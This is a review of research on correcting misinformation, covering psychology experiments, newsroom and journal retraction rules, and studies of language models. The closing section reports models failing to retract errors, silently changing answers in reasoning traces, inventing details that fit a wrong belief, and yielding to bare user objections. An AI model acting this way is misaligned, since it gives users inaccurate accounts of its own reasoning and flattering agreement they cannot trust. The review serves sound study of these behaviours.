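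In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested the same possibility in three experiments with 1,156 participants. They used causes of events, which matter more to a reader than the color of a car. In the first experiment, 276 Americans read four invented news reports, one of them about a server crash. The reports varied in whether they gave a false cause and whether they later denied it. The denial did not backfire among people who had never read the false cause. A second experiment found no backfire after a week either. The third used stories in which readers were likely to doubt the denial, and found mixed evidence that the denial might increase reliance on the false cause. The risk for the manager therefore seems low, unless something in the message makes the denial look suspicious.

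### Replacing the cause

Adding an alternative explanation is the best-supported way to improve a correction. Walter and Murphy found an effect of r = .55 for corrections that appealed to coherence, compared with .35 for corrections overall. But this comparison is across experiments, which may have differed in other ways. A better test varies the correction within one experiment.

In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) tested whether corrections work better when they supply another cause for an event or name the claim being withdrawn. In the first experiment, 252 students read short messages, styled as Twitter posts, about a minibus accident. Four groups read a correction with both features, only one of them, or neither. Two more groups served as the usual comparisons. After about ten minutes on an unrelated task,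 everyone answered six questions designed to show whether they still relied on the withdrawn claim. Two further experiments extended the design.

Supplying an alternative reduced continued influence in all three experiments. Under some conditions, people who read a correction that both supplied an alternative and named the claim answered like people who had never seen the claim. On one of the two measures, people who read a correction with neither feature referred to the claim as often as people who had read no correction.

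Kan and colleagues point out that in most later experiments, an alternative explanation reduced reliance on a claim without ending it, although Johnson and Seifert's arson group also ended up close to people who had never read the claim. The quality of the alternative probably matters too. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* repeats the recommendation that an alternative should explain as much as the original claim and be about as complex. For example, a failed disk explains an overnight outage at least as well as an expired certificate does. "A configuration issue" is less likely to displace the certificate explanation, because it leaves the engineer wondering which setting was wrong and why the server failed when it did.

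### Useful and useless detail

Reviews of the research agree that detail helps. The American Psychological Association's statement says that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong, and *Effective mitigation* reports that long refutations seem to work better than one-sentence ones. But the detail has to bear on whether the claim is true. Explaining how the error happened seems to add little.

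Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, showed 365 Americans the warehouse fire story as a series of social media posts. One group read no correction, one read a plain correction, and two read corrections that also explained the false report, one blaming an honest mistake and the other a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced references to paint and gas, but the researchers found no evidence that either explanation made a correction more effective. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result.

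A statement such as "I confused your server's log with a similar example" gives the same sort of explanation. It may help the user decide how much to trust the assistant next time. But these experiments suggest it is unlikely to reduce the retracted claim's influence on the user's reasoning, and that the assistant would do better to say "your certificate is valid until March" instead.

Johnson, Seifert and a colleague had earlier tried a correction with more content. It said that the closet had actually held coffee and soda cans, which suggests how someone could have mistaken them for paint and gas cylinders. Corrections of this kind did only marginally better than plain ones. Telling the correction as a story doesn't seem to be necessary either, as Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020) indicate in the title of their registered report, *You don’t have to tell a story!*

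### Naming the false claim, and where to put it

Some experts feared that repeating a false claim would make it more familiar, so they recommended corrections that state only the facts. For an assistant, this would mean replying "a disk failed" without mentioning the certificate. The evidence now favors naming the false claim, although not every study found a benefit. In the original fire study, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found no difference in effect between a correction that said what was wrong and one that said only that an earlier message had been incorrect. In later experiments by Ecker and other researchers, corrections that repeated the false claim reduced its influence more than those that didn't.

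*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* adapted these later experiments by tracking the eye movements of 74 students as they read 12 pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article blamed a fire on arson and the second blamed it on lightning. Some students read only the new cause, while others first read a reminder that earlier reports had blamed arson and that the authorities had ruled this out. Students who saw the reminder read faster and remembered the event better. Among those who didn't, slower readers tended to rely less on the false cause, though the researchers call this result tentative. One explanation is that students without a reminder had to notice the contradiction themselves, and only the slower readers did.

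A correction that repeats the false claim can put it before or after the fact. Theories of memory have supported both orders. The fact should come last if people remember best what they read last, but first if the opening of a message shapes how they interpret the rest. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared correction formats in four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on the human causes of climate change, followed by a correction that gave the myth first, the fact first or only the fact.

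| Measure after the correction | Myth first | Fact first | Fact only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs about climate change (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause warming (correction: 97%) | 76.7% | 88.7% | 88.1% |
| Estimated human contribution to warming (0 to 100) | 57.7 | 64.0 | 61.8 |

Only the estimate of scientific agreement differed significantly between the formats. It came from a single question, so the researchers gave the difference little weight until they could test it again. In their second experiment, 1,002 students in an online course watched some lectures that began with the myth and others that began with the fact. The last two experiments covered subjects such as vaccines, alcohol and hypnotism, and included comparisons with uncorrected myths. Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded from all four experiments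 that format makes little difference as long as a correction contains the key ingredients.

The fact-only format may have a longer-lasting effect. An earlier study, described in the same paper, followed people for three weeks and found that affirming a true statement changed beliefs more lastingly over the first week than retracting a false one. This doesn't settle which format an assistant should use, because the user has usually just read the false claim and may have copied it into a document. An engineer who reads only "a disk failed" could think this was a second problem, in addition to the one wrongly reported earlier.

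### Repetition and delay

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well against claims people have heard several times. Repeating the correction can partly compensate. In *Correcting false information in memory*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) varied how often people read a false claim and how often they read its retraction. Repeated retractions reduced the influence of a claim that people had read repeatedly, but they failed to eliminate the influence of even a claim that had made a weak impression. Repeating a correction therefore seems to reduce the effect of a well-learned claim toward some minimum without removing it.

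A model can repeat an error in a conversation without anyone noticing. For example, it may wrongly mention an expired certificate in its first diagnosis, in a list of next steps and in a draft of the report, so a one-sentence retraction then has to counter three statements.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when they came some time after the claim. In Johnson and Seifert's fire story, placing the retraction several messages later made no significant difference, but that gap lasted only a few minutes. A gap of days may do more harm, partly because people have more chances to repeat the claim or act on it. An assistant that discovers its mistake should therefore say so at once, though there is no evidence here that a correction one reply later is much worse than an immediate one.

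The other period is between the correction and the moment someone needs to remember it. *Debriefing works* followed people who had read fabricated news stories and then received a detailed explanation that the stories were false. A week later, both belief in the stories and false memories of the events had declined. People found new false stories more believable than the debunked ones, and many who still remembered a debunked event said they didn't believe it had happened. A thorough explanation from the people who made up the stories is close to the best correction one could design, so a brief retraction in a chat may not last as well.

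### The source of the correction

People are more likely to accept a correction from a source that seems competent and honest. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preregistered experiment on false scientific claims, varied the apparent expertise, integrity and benevolence of the person making the correction. Expertise and integrity in particular led people to believe the correction more and to trust its source. But in the experiments on claims associated with Trump, the source of the correction mattered less than the researchers had expected, and less than whether people supported the person who had made the false claim.

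Walter and Tukachinsky found that a claim is harder to correct when people have attributed it to a credible source, and that corrections succeed more often when they come from the source of the misinformation itself. The more users trust an AI assistant, the harder its errors may be to correct, but the assistant is also best placed to correct them.

Self-correction may work better because it leaves nobody defending the false claim. When a different source makes the correction, a reader has to decide between the two. A source also seems to have little to gain by admitting a mistake, which may make the admission more believable. This argument is weaker if the source seems unreliable in general or gives in easily to pressure. The finding should also be treated with some caution, because it compares experiments that differed in more than who made the correction, and Sen and Lee's chatbot Drew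 was no better than other sources at reducing belief in its own false claim.

Readers may care less whether a correction comes from a machine than whether it is convincing. The American Psychological Association's statement cites a study in which corrections were equally effective whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user. It also cites evidence that a correction's tone (uncivil, affirming or neutral) made no difference. Neither study involved an AI assistant retracting its own answer.

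### What an assistant can do in one reply

A correction can include the most useful features in a few sentences. Once the engineer has pasted in the log, the assistant could write: "I said that an expired certificate caused the outage. That was wrong, because the certificate is valid until March. The log shows that a disk failed at 2:14 a.m., and the server stopped a minute later." This identifies the false claim, gives a reason to reject it and provides another cause that explains the same events. The assistant can put these parts in whichever order reads most naturally. If the engineer later asks for a final version of the report, the assistant can repeat the retraction alongside the recommendation about certificates.

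The alternative explanation is the hardest part to supply, because the assistant often doesn't know what happened. If every retraction had to include a cause, a language model could easily produce a plausible one and replace its first false diagnosis with a second. It would be safer to say that the cause is still unknown and which log to check for it. The experiments mostly compare a known alternative with none, so they provide little evidence of how well such an answer would work in place of an explanation.

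Swire-Thompson and colleagues' results on order seem fairly likely to carry over to conversation, because they covered several subjects and used an online course as well as written corrections. The benefit of an alternative explanation is also likely to carry over, since an engineer needs a cause for the outage at least as much as a reader needs one for a fictional fire. The size of these effects in conversation is much less certain. Corrections should work better in chat, because a user can scroll up, ask why the assistant changed its answer and check the log, whereas participants in the fire experiments could not turn back a page.

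Other differences suggest that corrections may work less well for an assistant's users than for the participants in these experiments. Participants read a claim that they had not asked for and would never use. The engineer asked for the diagnosis and based a recommendation on it, which makes the certificate central to the engineer's understanding of the outage. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found that central claims had more continued influence than peripheral ones. Experimenters also usually present their corrections as true, but a user who has seen an assistant withdraw a right answer is in much the same position as the readers in Prike and colleagues' third experiment, the only one of the three that showed any sign of a correction making matters worse.

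## What do newspapers and scientific journals require of a retraction?

Newspaper and journal editors were writing corrections long before psychologists tested them. Their rules cover questions that the experiments leave out, including who may withdraw a claim, what happens to the original text, and what to publish while nobody knows whether the claim is false. Some of the rules help readers stop relying on an error, while others exist to treat people fairly, satisfy the law, or keep an honest record of what a newspaper or journal published. An AI assistant that copied all of these rules could still retract its errors badly, because some of them address problems that don't arise in conversation.

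### What newsrooms require

The Associated Press, a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, is especially strict about labels. Its published standards, *Telling the Story*, require journalists to call the repair of a factual error a correction, never a fix, a change or a minor edit. Journalists must admit the error as soon as possible to both subscribing editors and the public, for instance in a note at the bottom of the story. If the error dates from a previous day, the agency asks subscribers that used the information to carry the correction too.

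*Section 3* of the BBC's editorial guidelines, which covers accuracy, tells staff to set out what was wrong as well as putting it right. In online text, they must do this for any mistake that alters the editorial meaning, and make it clear that they have amended the article. *Be Transparent About Corrections*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, is more general. It requires producers to promptly issue a correction that is "abundantly clear to the audience", on whatever platform the error occurred.

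Many British newspapers and magazines follow a professional code, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces by contract. The code requires them to correct a significant inaccuracy promptly and "with due prominence", and to apologize where appropriate (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026).

| | Associated Press | BBC | Editors' Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The word "correction", with no euphemisms | A clear sign that the text has changed | No set label |
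| What was wrong and what is right | Labels and notes that point out the correction | Both | No set content |
| Placement | Notes to subscribing editors and to the public | Broadcast corrections timed for the original audience | Due prominence, as IPSO decides |
| Promptness | As soon as possible, and in the same newscast if a live broadcast allows it | Promptly | Promptly |
| Silent edits | Barred, because the public must be able to see each correction | Barred online, with exceptions for legal or editorial reasons | No separate rule |

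The code's wording is the vaguest of the three, but an outside body, IPSO, can enforce it. InPublishing's *IPSO issues guidance on prominence for editors and journalists* reports that IPSO can dictate a correction's wording, size and placement. It used these powers after upholding a complaint about a May 2025 *Telegraph* article on a family who supposedly earned £345,000 and could no longer afford five holidays. According to the ruling, which the humor site The Poke (2026) reprinted, the newspaper had to publish IPSO's decision as a separate article, link to it from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours, and add a link to the apology it had already published.

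Prominence rules address the problem that corrections rarely attract as much attention as the original story, which the BBC mentions in its own guidelines. For broadcasters, prominence depends on when a correction airs rather than where it appears on a page. Under the rules of Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, they should normally correct significant mistakes in news on air and quickly. In *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* (2022), Ofcom found the BBC in breach over an evening bulletin that the BBC accepted had not been duly accurate.

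The ban on silent edits still lets editors change the text. The Associated Press overwrites the old version of a live online story, but readers must be able to see that it made a correction. Poynter (2018) reports that Reuters promises not to "disguise or bury corrections" in later versions of a story. The Online News Association describes criticism of the *New York Times* for changing a prominent breaking story without telling readers at the time. Without a notice, someone who quoted the earlier version can't tell whether the newspaper withdrew the claim or cut it for length.

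Written policy is also a poor guide to daily practice. Mayer, who advises newsrooms, says in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* that many reporters don't know their newsroom's policy and that editors often apply it inconsistently.

### Corrections, clarifications and editor's notes

Newspapers publish different notices for different problems. A correction fixes a factual error. A clarification deals with a statement that was accurate but incomplete or easy to misread. An editor's note usually concerns judgment, such as a decision to run a story without enough reporting. A retraction withdraws a story or its central claim. According to a column in the *Taipei Times* (2005), when the *New York Times* examined the deceptions of its reporter Jayson Blair, it published a long list of corrections but no retractions.

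The BBC published a typical clarification after a Radio 4 program about universities in September 2025. A contributor had described the difficulties that some academics face in their research, and the BBC explained in its *Corrections and Clarifications* what the contributor had been referring to.

Readers and even journalists have trouble telling corrections, clarifications and editor's notes apart. A commentary in Poynter (2013) criticized a *Washington Post* memo for not explaining how a clarification differed from the other two, and recommended keeping only corrections and editor's notes. Readers of the *New York Times* often asked about its corrections policy when they wrote to the public editor whom the Columbia Journalism Review had assigned to the paper. The vagueness also lets editors avoid admitting an error by calling it a "clarification", which implies that the reader misunderstood.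 The Associated Press prevents this by banning the word "clarifies" for factual errors.

Editors also have to decide which errors deserve a notice. The *Guardian*'s readers' editor, Chadwick, set out criteria for a formal correction when the newspaper was receiving about 30,000 messages a year from readers. It had published about 3,500 corrections and clarifications in the previous year. According to iMediaEthics, the criteria included the possible harm, the consequences of a misunderstanding, the item's prominence, the time since publication, and the legal and reputational risks. The *New York Times* has not posted corrections for typing errors, but its policy has been to add a note whenever it changes a fact in an article.

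### When a paper is wrong, and when it is in doubt

Scientific journals follow a more formal system, which most take from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organization for editors and publishers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found that nine of the ten publishers it compared were members. But membership doesn't always cover everything a publisher produces. The membership of ACM, a computing society, covers 48 journals but none of its other publications.

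The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) published the third version of its retraction guidelines on September 4, 2025, together with separate guidance on expressions of concern, the notices a journal issues while doubts about a paper are unresolved. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), a retraction is meant to correct the literature and alert readers to findings they can't rely on, "not to punish the authors". The guidelines cover retractions for honest errors as well as for fraud.

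The main ground for retraction is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. Editors may also retract a paper because of plagiarism, unethical research, corrupted peer review or authors whose identity they cannot verify. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's new guidelines expand the grounds related to paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale, and list undisclosed use of AI as a form of misrepresentation. Some of these grounds have little to do with whether a result is true. A plagiarized measurement may be accurate, for example, but an editor may still retract the paper because someone else deserves the credit.

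A correction is enough when the main conclusions still hold. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), applies this even to errors throughout an article, such as a coding mistake that changes many numbers but not the direction of the results. If an honest error changes the conclusions, the journal can consider retracting the paper and replacing it with a corrected version. According to the editorial *La retractación de artículos científicos*, this option is suitable when the underlying research is still sound, and the new version should come with an open account of what happened and what the authors changed.

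An editor can issue an expression of concern when they have good reason to doubt a paper but not enough information to decide whether to correct or retract it. COPE recommends issuing one when settling a credible concern will take some time, for example several months. The editor may later find that the paper needs no change, correct or retract it, or report that the question could not be resolved. If it could not be resolved, for example because the authors no longer have the necessary data, the notice can remain permanently.

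Journals have one notice for papers found to be wrong and another, the expression of concern, for papers that may be wrong and are still being investigated. The second lets an editor warn readers early without accusing authors of an unproven error. But Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) reported that expressions of concern can stay in place indefinitely, leaving researchers unsure how to interpret the paper. One commenter on COPE's *Expressions of Concern* objected to the name, because "concern" implies that something is wrong when often a question is merely open. The commenter thought that editors therefore wait too long to use the notice, and would have preferred a neutral note at the start and another to announce the outcome.

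### What a retraction notice must contain

A retraction notice has to identify the paper, name who is retracting it and give the reason. Nancy Chescheir, chair of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), told Retraction Watch that some notices do little more than announce the retraction, so readers can't tell what the problem was. Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, notices should also mention relevant outside investigations and be free to read. Editors may name the person who raised the problem if they have permission.

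ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* also requires journals to make the notice easy to find. The notice must appear in the table of contents so that databases index it, and its heading must include the title of the original article. The notice and the paper must link to each other. The link from the paper warns readers who arrive through an old citation and don't know about the retraction. The journal must also mark the abstract, the full text and the PDF as retracted, since a reader may open only one of them.

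A retracted paper should stay public. If a journal deleted it, readers of later papers that cite it could not check what those papers had taken from it, and critics could not judge whether the retraction was justified. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* lists removal as a separate action for this reason and notes that retracted papers typically remain on publishers' websites. The BBC similarly prefers corrections and clarifications to permanent removal of its journalism, according to its *Guidance* on removing online content. The drawback of keeping retracted papers public is that researchers can go on citing them.

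The medical editors prefer that authors sign the retraction, but the editor decides whether to retract. COPE insists on leaving the decision to the editor, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. Publishers may investigate and advise, but they have commercial interests. Authors may refuse to admit a serious error, so an editor can retract a paper over their objections.

COPE asks editors to publish the notice as soon as they are convinced that the paper is seriously flawed, without waiting for uncooperative authors or for a university to finish its inquiry. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this was still too vague and that journals should publish within a few weeks of deciding. Chescheir replied that COPE had set no deadline because the time needed to reach a decision varies widely.

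Grey's impatience is understandable. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* followed 243 papers with problematic images from research on a type of brain hemorrhage. By July 30, 2025, journals had corrected 55 of them, retracted 19 and issued expressions of concern about 7. In one case, the publisher replaced an image without a notice, then added the notice months later, after the researchers complained.

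### Which rules help readers

The BBC's requirement to state what is right has the strongest support from psychology, because it often gives readers an alternative explanation. A typical journal retraction notice withdraws a finding without replacing it. This is understandable, because editors seldom know what a sound version of the study would have found. Retraction with republication does supply a corrected version, so the psychological evidence suggests it should be the most effective notice journals have.

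Newsrooms disagree about whether to restate the error. Columbia Journalism Review's *To repeat or not to repeat?* describes the policy of Derek Donovan, readers' editor of the *Kansas City Star*. Under his policy, a correction for printing "Jamie Smith" instead of "Jamie Smyth" should say that the paper misspelled the name but not how, so that the mistake doesn't appear in print twice. The *New York Times* takes the opposite view, and the *Washington Post* memo told staff to generally say exactly what was wrong. Experiments on false causes support the *Times* and the *Post*. They don't show that Donovan is wrong about names, because someone who believes that a certificate caused an outage has probably drawn further conclusions that need revising, while readers draw none from a misspelling.

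Journals require a reason for each retraction, and the rule covers both why the result is false and how the error arose. Knowing why a result is false ("the authors counted 40 patients twice") gives readers grounds to reject it. Explaining whether the error arose from fraud or honest mistake seems to add little, as Connor Desai and Reimers found. Editors need that explanation anyway, because it protects honest authors from suspicion and warns readers about dishonest ones, whose other work the medical editors no longer assume to be valid.

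Experiments give some support for retracting promptly, because corrections tend to work less well after a delay. COPE argues that every month before a notice appears gives more people time to cite the paper or act on its findings, which is true whatever the effect of delay on memory. COPE's argument is the stronger one for an assistant whose user is about to send a report.

The experiments offer little guidance on prominence, because they showed the correction to every participant. Studies in which reminders of the original claim helped people notice the conflict indirectly support using a visible label. But a label isn't enough on its own, since many readers in van Huijstee and colleagues' study doubted a clearly labeled correction. Prominence is also partly a matter of fairness to anyone a newspaper has wrongly accused on its front page. The law also affects how corrections are made. BBC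 staff must consult lawyers before correcting a statement that may be defamatory, and Donovan's rule resembles the practice of not repeating a libel.

Some notices do little more than keep the record accurate. *Correction*, a notice for an article about a disputed retraction, reprints a sentence of more than 30 words, then prints it again with only one change, from "2015" to "2015a" in a citation. The missing letter probably didn't affect any reader's understanding of the article, but it could have led someone tracing the reference to the wrong paper.

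Both professions also try to make admitting errors less frightening. According to the American Press Institute, the *New York Times* praises writers who volunteer corrections to their own stories, because journalists who fear punishment tend to hide mistakes. BMJ's *Correction and retraction policies* treats honest errors as a normal part of science that authors should report. These practices concern whether anyone learns of an error at all, which the experiments don't test because they start with a known error.

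### The certificate and the disk, as an editor would handle them

Suppose an editor had to choose a notice for each mistake that an assistant might make about the server outage.

| Notice | When it fits | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A detail is wrong but the diagnosis stands | "I gave the time of the disk failure as 2:41 a.m. It was 2:14." |
| Clarification | The statement was accurate but easy to misread | "By 'the server', I meant the login server and not the whole site." |
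| Editor's note | The problem is one of judgment | "I should have told you that I made this diagnosis without seeing the logs." |
| Expression of concern | There is a credible doubt but not enough evidence | "Other services that use this certificate kept running, so my diagnosis is in doubt. Please hold the report until we have checked the disk log." |
| Retraction | The diagnosis is unreliable | "I said that an expired certificate caused the outage. That was wrong, because it is valid until March. I don't yet know the cause." |
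| Retraction with republication | The conclusion changes but much of the work is sound | "I have withdrawn my draft and rewritten it. The cause and the recommendation are different, and the timeline is the same." |

The hedge "The certificate explanation may not be entirely accurate" fits none of these rows. It resembles an expression of concern, but it lacks a reason for the doubt and any indication of what would settle it. It also leaves unclear whether a detail or the diagnosis is wrong, and editors use different notices for the two.

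A journal would not issue a notice either if the engineer's only objection were "That can't be right." COPE reserves expressions of concern for doubts that are "substantial and credible enough" to justify alerting readers, and an objection without a reason doesn't meet that standard. The objection would still be a good reason for the editor to look at the evidence again. An assistant can likewise check the log, or ask for it, before deciding whether to withdraw anything.

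Kristin Inman of the American Physiological Society summarizes the COPE guidance in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. Her grounds for retraction include reviews whose conclusions rely on content that a journal has since corrected or retracted, so a review can be retracted even if its own authors made no mistake. The engineer's draft similarly relies on the certificate claim. The assistant should ask which parts depend on that claim, and the recommendation to automate renewals will be the first part to remove.

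Other rules have no counterpart in a conversation. A journal stamps "retracted" on the original paper, but an assistant normally can't mark a reply it has already sent. The retraction appears further down and can refer back to the first answer, but someone who scrolls up, or who receives only a copy of that answer, sees the false diagnosis with no warning. The lack of rules on prominence matters less, because the engineer will probably read the next message, although an assistant can still bury a retraction in the fourth paragraph of a long reply about replacing disks.

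The assistant also has no separate editor, so it rules on complaints about its own claims. COPE gives editors the final decision on retractions so that neither authors nor publishers can protect a paper out of self-interest. The assistant faces pressure to retract its claims as well as to defend them, since agreeing with the engineer is the easiest way to end the dispute.

An expression of concern is meant to be followed by an answer. A journal can publish that answer several months later, but an assistant usually can't write to the engineer after the conversation ends. If the assistant leaves the diagnosis in doubt, it has to tell the engineer how to settle it, for instance by looking for disk errors in the hour before the outage.

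COPE's new rules cover batch retractions, in which a journal retracts many papers because of the same manipulation. Each notice must state that the paper belongs to an affected group, and authors who had no part in the fraud may get a fresh review. These rules have no equivalent in a single conversation. An assistant that mistakes disk failures for expired certificates may have misled many engineers, but within one conversation it normally cannot know who they are.

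## What do AI models do when they have made an error?

Language models seldom withdraw a wrong answer unprompted, even when they can answer questions that expose the mistake, so the user is often the one who notices it. They also tend to repeat an error when the user just asks again, and a withdrawn claim can still shape their later replies. All of this evidence comes from AI systems rather than from people, but much of it comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings.

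### Errors that a model could have caught

Yang and Jia asked whether models retract errors that they have the knowledge to recognize. They began with two kinds of questions that models often get wrong. One asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other named a parent, such as Joe Jackson, and asked for their child.

If a model answered the question about New York with "Hillary Clinton", the researchers asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept only wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted and right answers for which it passed every check. They then showed the model the original question and its answer, as if it had just given that answer, and let it continue the text. A larger model judged whether the continuation withdrew the answer and agreed with human readers on 77 of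 80 examples.

The results for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were as follows.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted (profession and birthplace) | Wrong answers retracted (child of a parent) | Share of retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% | 90% and 77% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% | 99% and 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% | 88% and 97% |

The models therefore missed between 74% and 99% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. The answers they did retract were usually wrong, although the figures in the last column also depend on how many right answers each test contained.

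In some of these cases, the model didn't retract its error because it had already stopped writing. On the profession questions, Llama3.1-8B stopped immediately after its answer 74% of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B almost never stopped there, and it retracted even less often.

### The model's momentary belief

A model might fail to retract such an error for two reasons. Its internal state may represent the answer as right while the model is writing, or may represent it as wrong without this affecting the text. To find out which, Yang and Jia used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or part of a word as it processes text.

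They trained the probe on 2,400 question-and-answer pairs from other datasets, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, to distinguish the two using the model's hidden state just after the answer. They call the probe's score the model's momentary belief, which need not resemble a human belief. On the models' own answers, the score predicted poorly whether an answer was correct but much better whether the model would retract it. This favors the first explanation. While writing, the models mostly represented their wrong answers as correct, even though they could contradict those answers when asked separately.

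To test whether this state causes retraction, the researchers altered it. They calculated a direction *v* by subtracting the average hidden state after wrong answers from the average after right answers. At the last token of a new answer, they then added α*v* to the hidden state to move it toward "right", or subtracted α*v* to move it toward "wrong", where α sets the strength of the change. Moving the state toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and moving it toward "right" cut retractions almost to zero.

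The 70% figure covers right answers as well as wrong ones, so it shows that the models were more willing to retract, not necessarily that their judgment was better. Yang and Jia got a more useful result by fine-tuning models (training them further on selected examples) to withdraw wrong answers and stand by right ones. This worked on similar questions, mainly because the models' momentary beliefs became more accurate. Telling a model to admit mistakes may therefore achieve little by itself, since the model can follow the instruction only when something marks the answer as a mistake.

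### Reasoning models

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. These models often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right", but they also explore alternatives needlessly. Studies from 2026 suggest that these expressions of doubt don't reliably show that a model has corrected anything.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning traces of four open models and let them continue. On school-level math problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected and reached a wrong conclusion in the trace, but still gave the right final answer, in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% of these problems and 82% of a harder set. Users who read only the R1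 models' final answers will usually get the right one, but those who rely on the trace will find that the answer has changed without explanation, as in a newspaper's silent edit.

The models did much worse with their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that models reached a wrong conclusion in the trace but then gave the right answer on less than 2% of all questions. On the school-level problems, that works out to about 5% to 11% of the traces that had gone wrong. The figure excludes errors that a model fixed before it finished reasoning, but the researchers found few of those either.

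Models also often doubted a wrong belief without correcting it in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on interactive visual puzzles, such as moving a sofa around a corner. The paper examines 293 failed attempts by three open models, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8, and traces each failure to one decisive wrong belief. In 68% of the attempts, this belief appeared within the first two steps. The model questioned the belief at least once in its reasoning in 89.4% of the attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of these it went back to the wrong one. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, a model calculated the right cell and then submitted its first guess instead.

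The sample excludes attempts in which the model corrected itself and solved the puzzle, so these percentages aren't general correction rates. They do show that longer reasoning can entrench an error. In 74% of the failures, the model reported a detail that fitted its belief but was not on the screen. This share rose from 58% in the shortest quarter of traces to 85% in the longest.

Better-known commercial models do not necessarily revise more readily. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models a series of updates that either fitted an earlier conclusion or undermined it. When an update should have changed the answer from yes to no, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got it right 3.5% of the time. Its accuracy was about 94 percentage points higher on updates that fitted its earlier conclusion, whereas the gap for the much smaller Gemma-4-12B was 8 points.

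### Errors that survive a follow-up

A user who suspects an error can ask again, object, start a new chat or supply the right answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared these options on short trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of 200 questions wrong, and Tran then replayed the same conversations, varying the user's second message.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
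|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 |
| Says the answer is correct and asks again | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 |
| States the correct answer | 57 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 |

The objection hardly mattered compared with the answer in the user's message. The bare objection also made the model abandon 71 of its 119 right answers.

Tran then tried to repair the 81 errors that had survived the request to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn fixed two of them, and continuing to the tenth fixed one more. Neither a fresh chat nor an option to abstain fixed any. The option to abstain did stop most of the errors, because the model declined to answer 94% of these questions, but it also declined 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Supplying the correct answer repaired 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording, and a tentative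 "I think it's..." worked about as well as a firm statement.

Two preregistered replications, with 61 to 230 persistent errors per model, gave similar results for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Under the preregistered scoring, each message that didn't supply an answer repaired fewer than 15% of the errors in every model. Mistral's high repair rate when given an answer was partly an artifact, because the model sometimes mentioned the answer only to reject it.

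Yang and Jia selected errors that a model could recognize, but Tran included every error that lasted, even those where the model may not have known the answer. If it didn't know, asking again could hardly have helped. A high repair rate also doesn't mean that the model recognized its mistake. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 77 right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong answer, so it seems to have adopted whatever the user supplied.

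Tran tested whether evidence helped by inserting one sentence from a reference document into the conversation. A sentence containing the correct answer repaired 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, depending on the model, while a sentence on the right topic that lacked the answer repaired at most 12%. For the engineer with the failed server, this suggests that asking "Are you sure?" will do almost nothing to get the right diagnosis, and that pasting in the log entry about the disk will work much better.

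A model that has argued for an error can persist in it even after being given the right answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that a note naming the correct answer fixed 80.2% of a model's errors when the conversation contained no earlier reply, but only 23.3% when it included the model's own reasoning and answer. Tran's models had given short answers without reasoning, which may be why corrections worked so well on them. An assistant that has written three paragraphs on expired certificates could be harder to correct.

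### Withdrawn claims that remain in the conversation

Even if the assistant retracts the certificate claim, the claim stays in the conversation, so models may show a continued influence effect, as people do.

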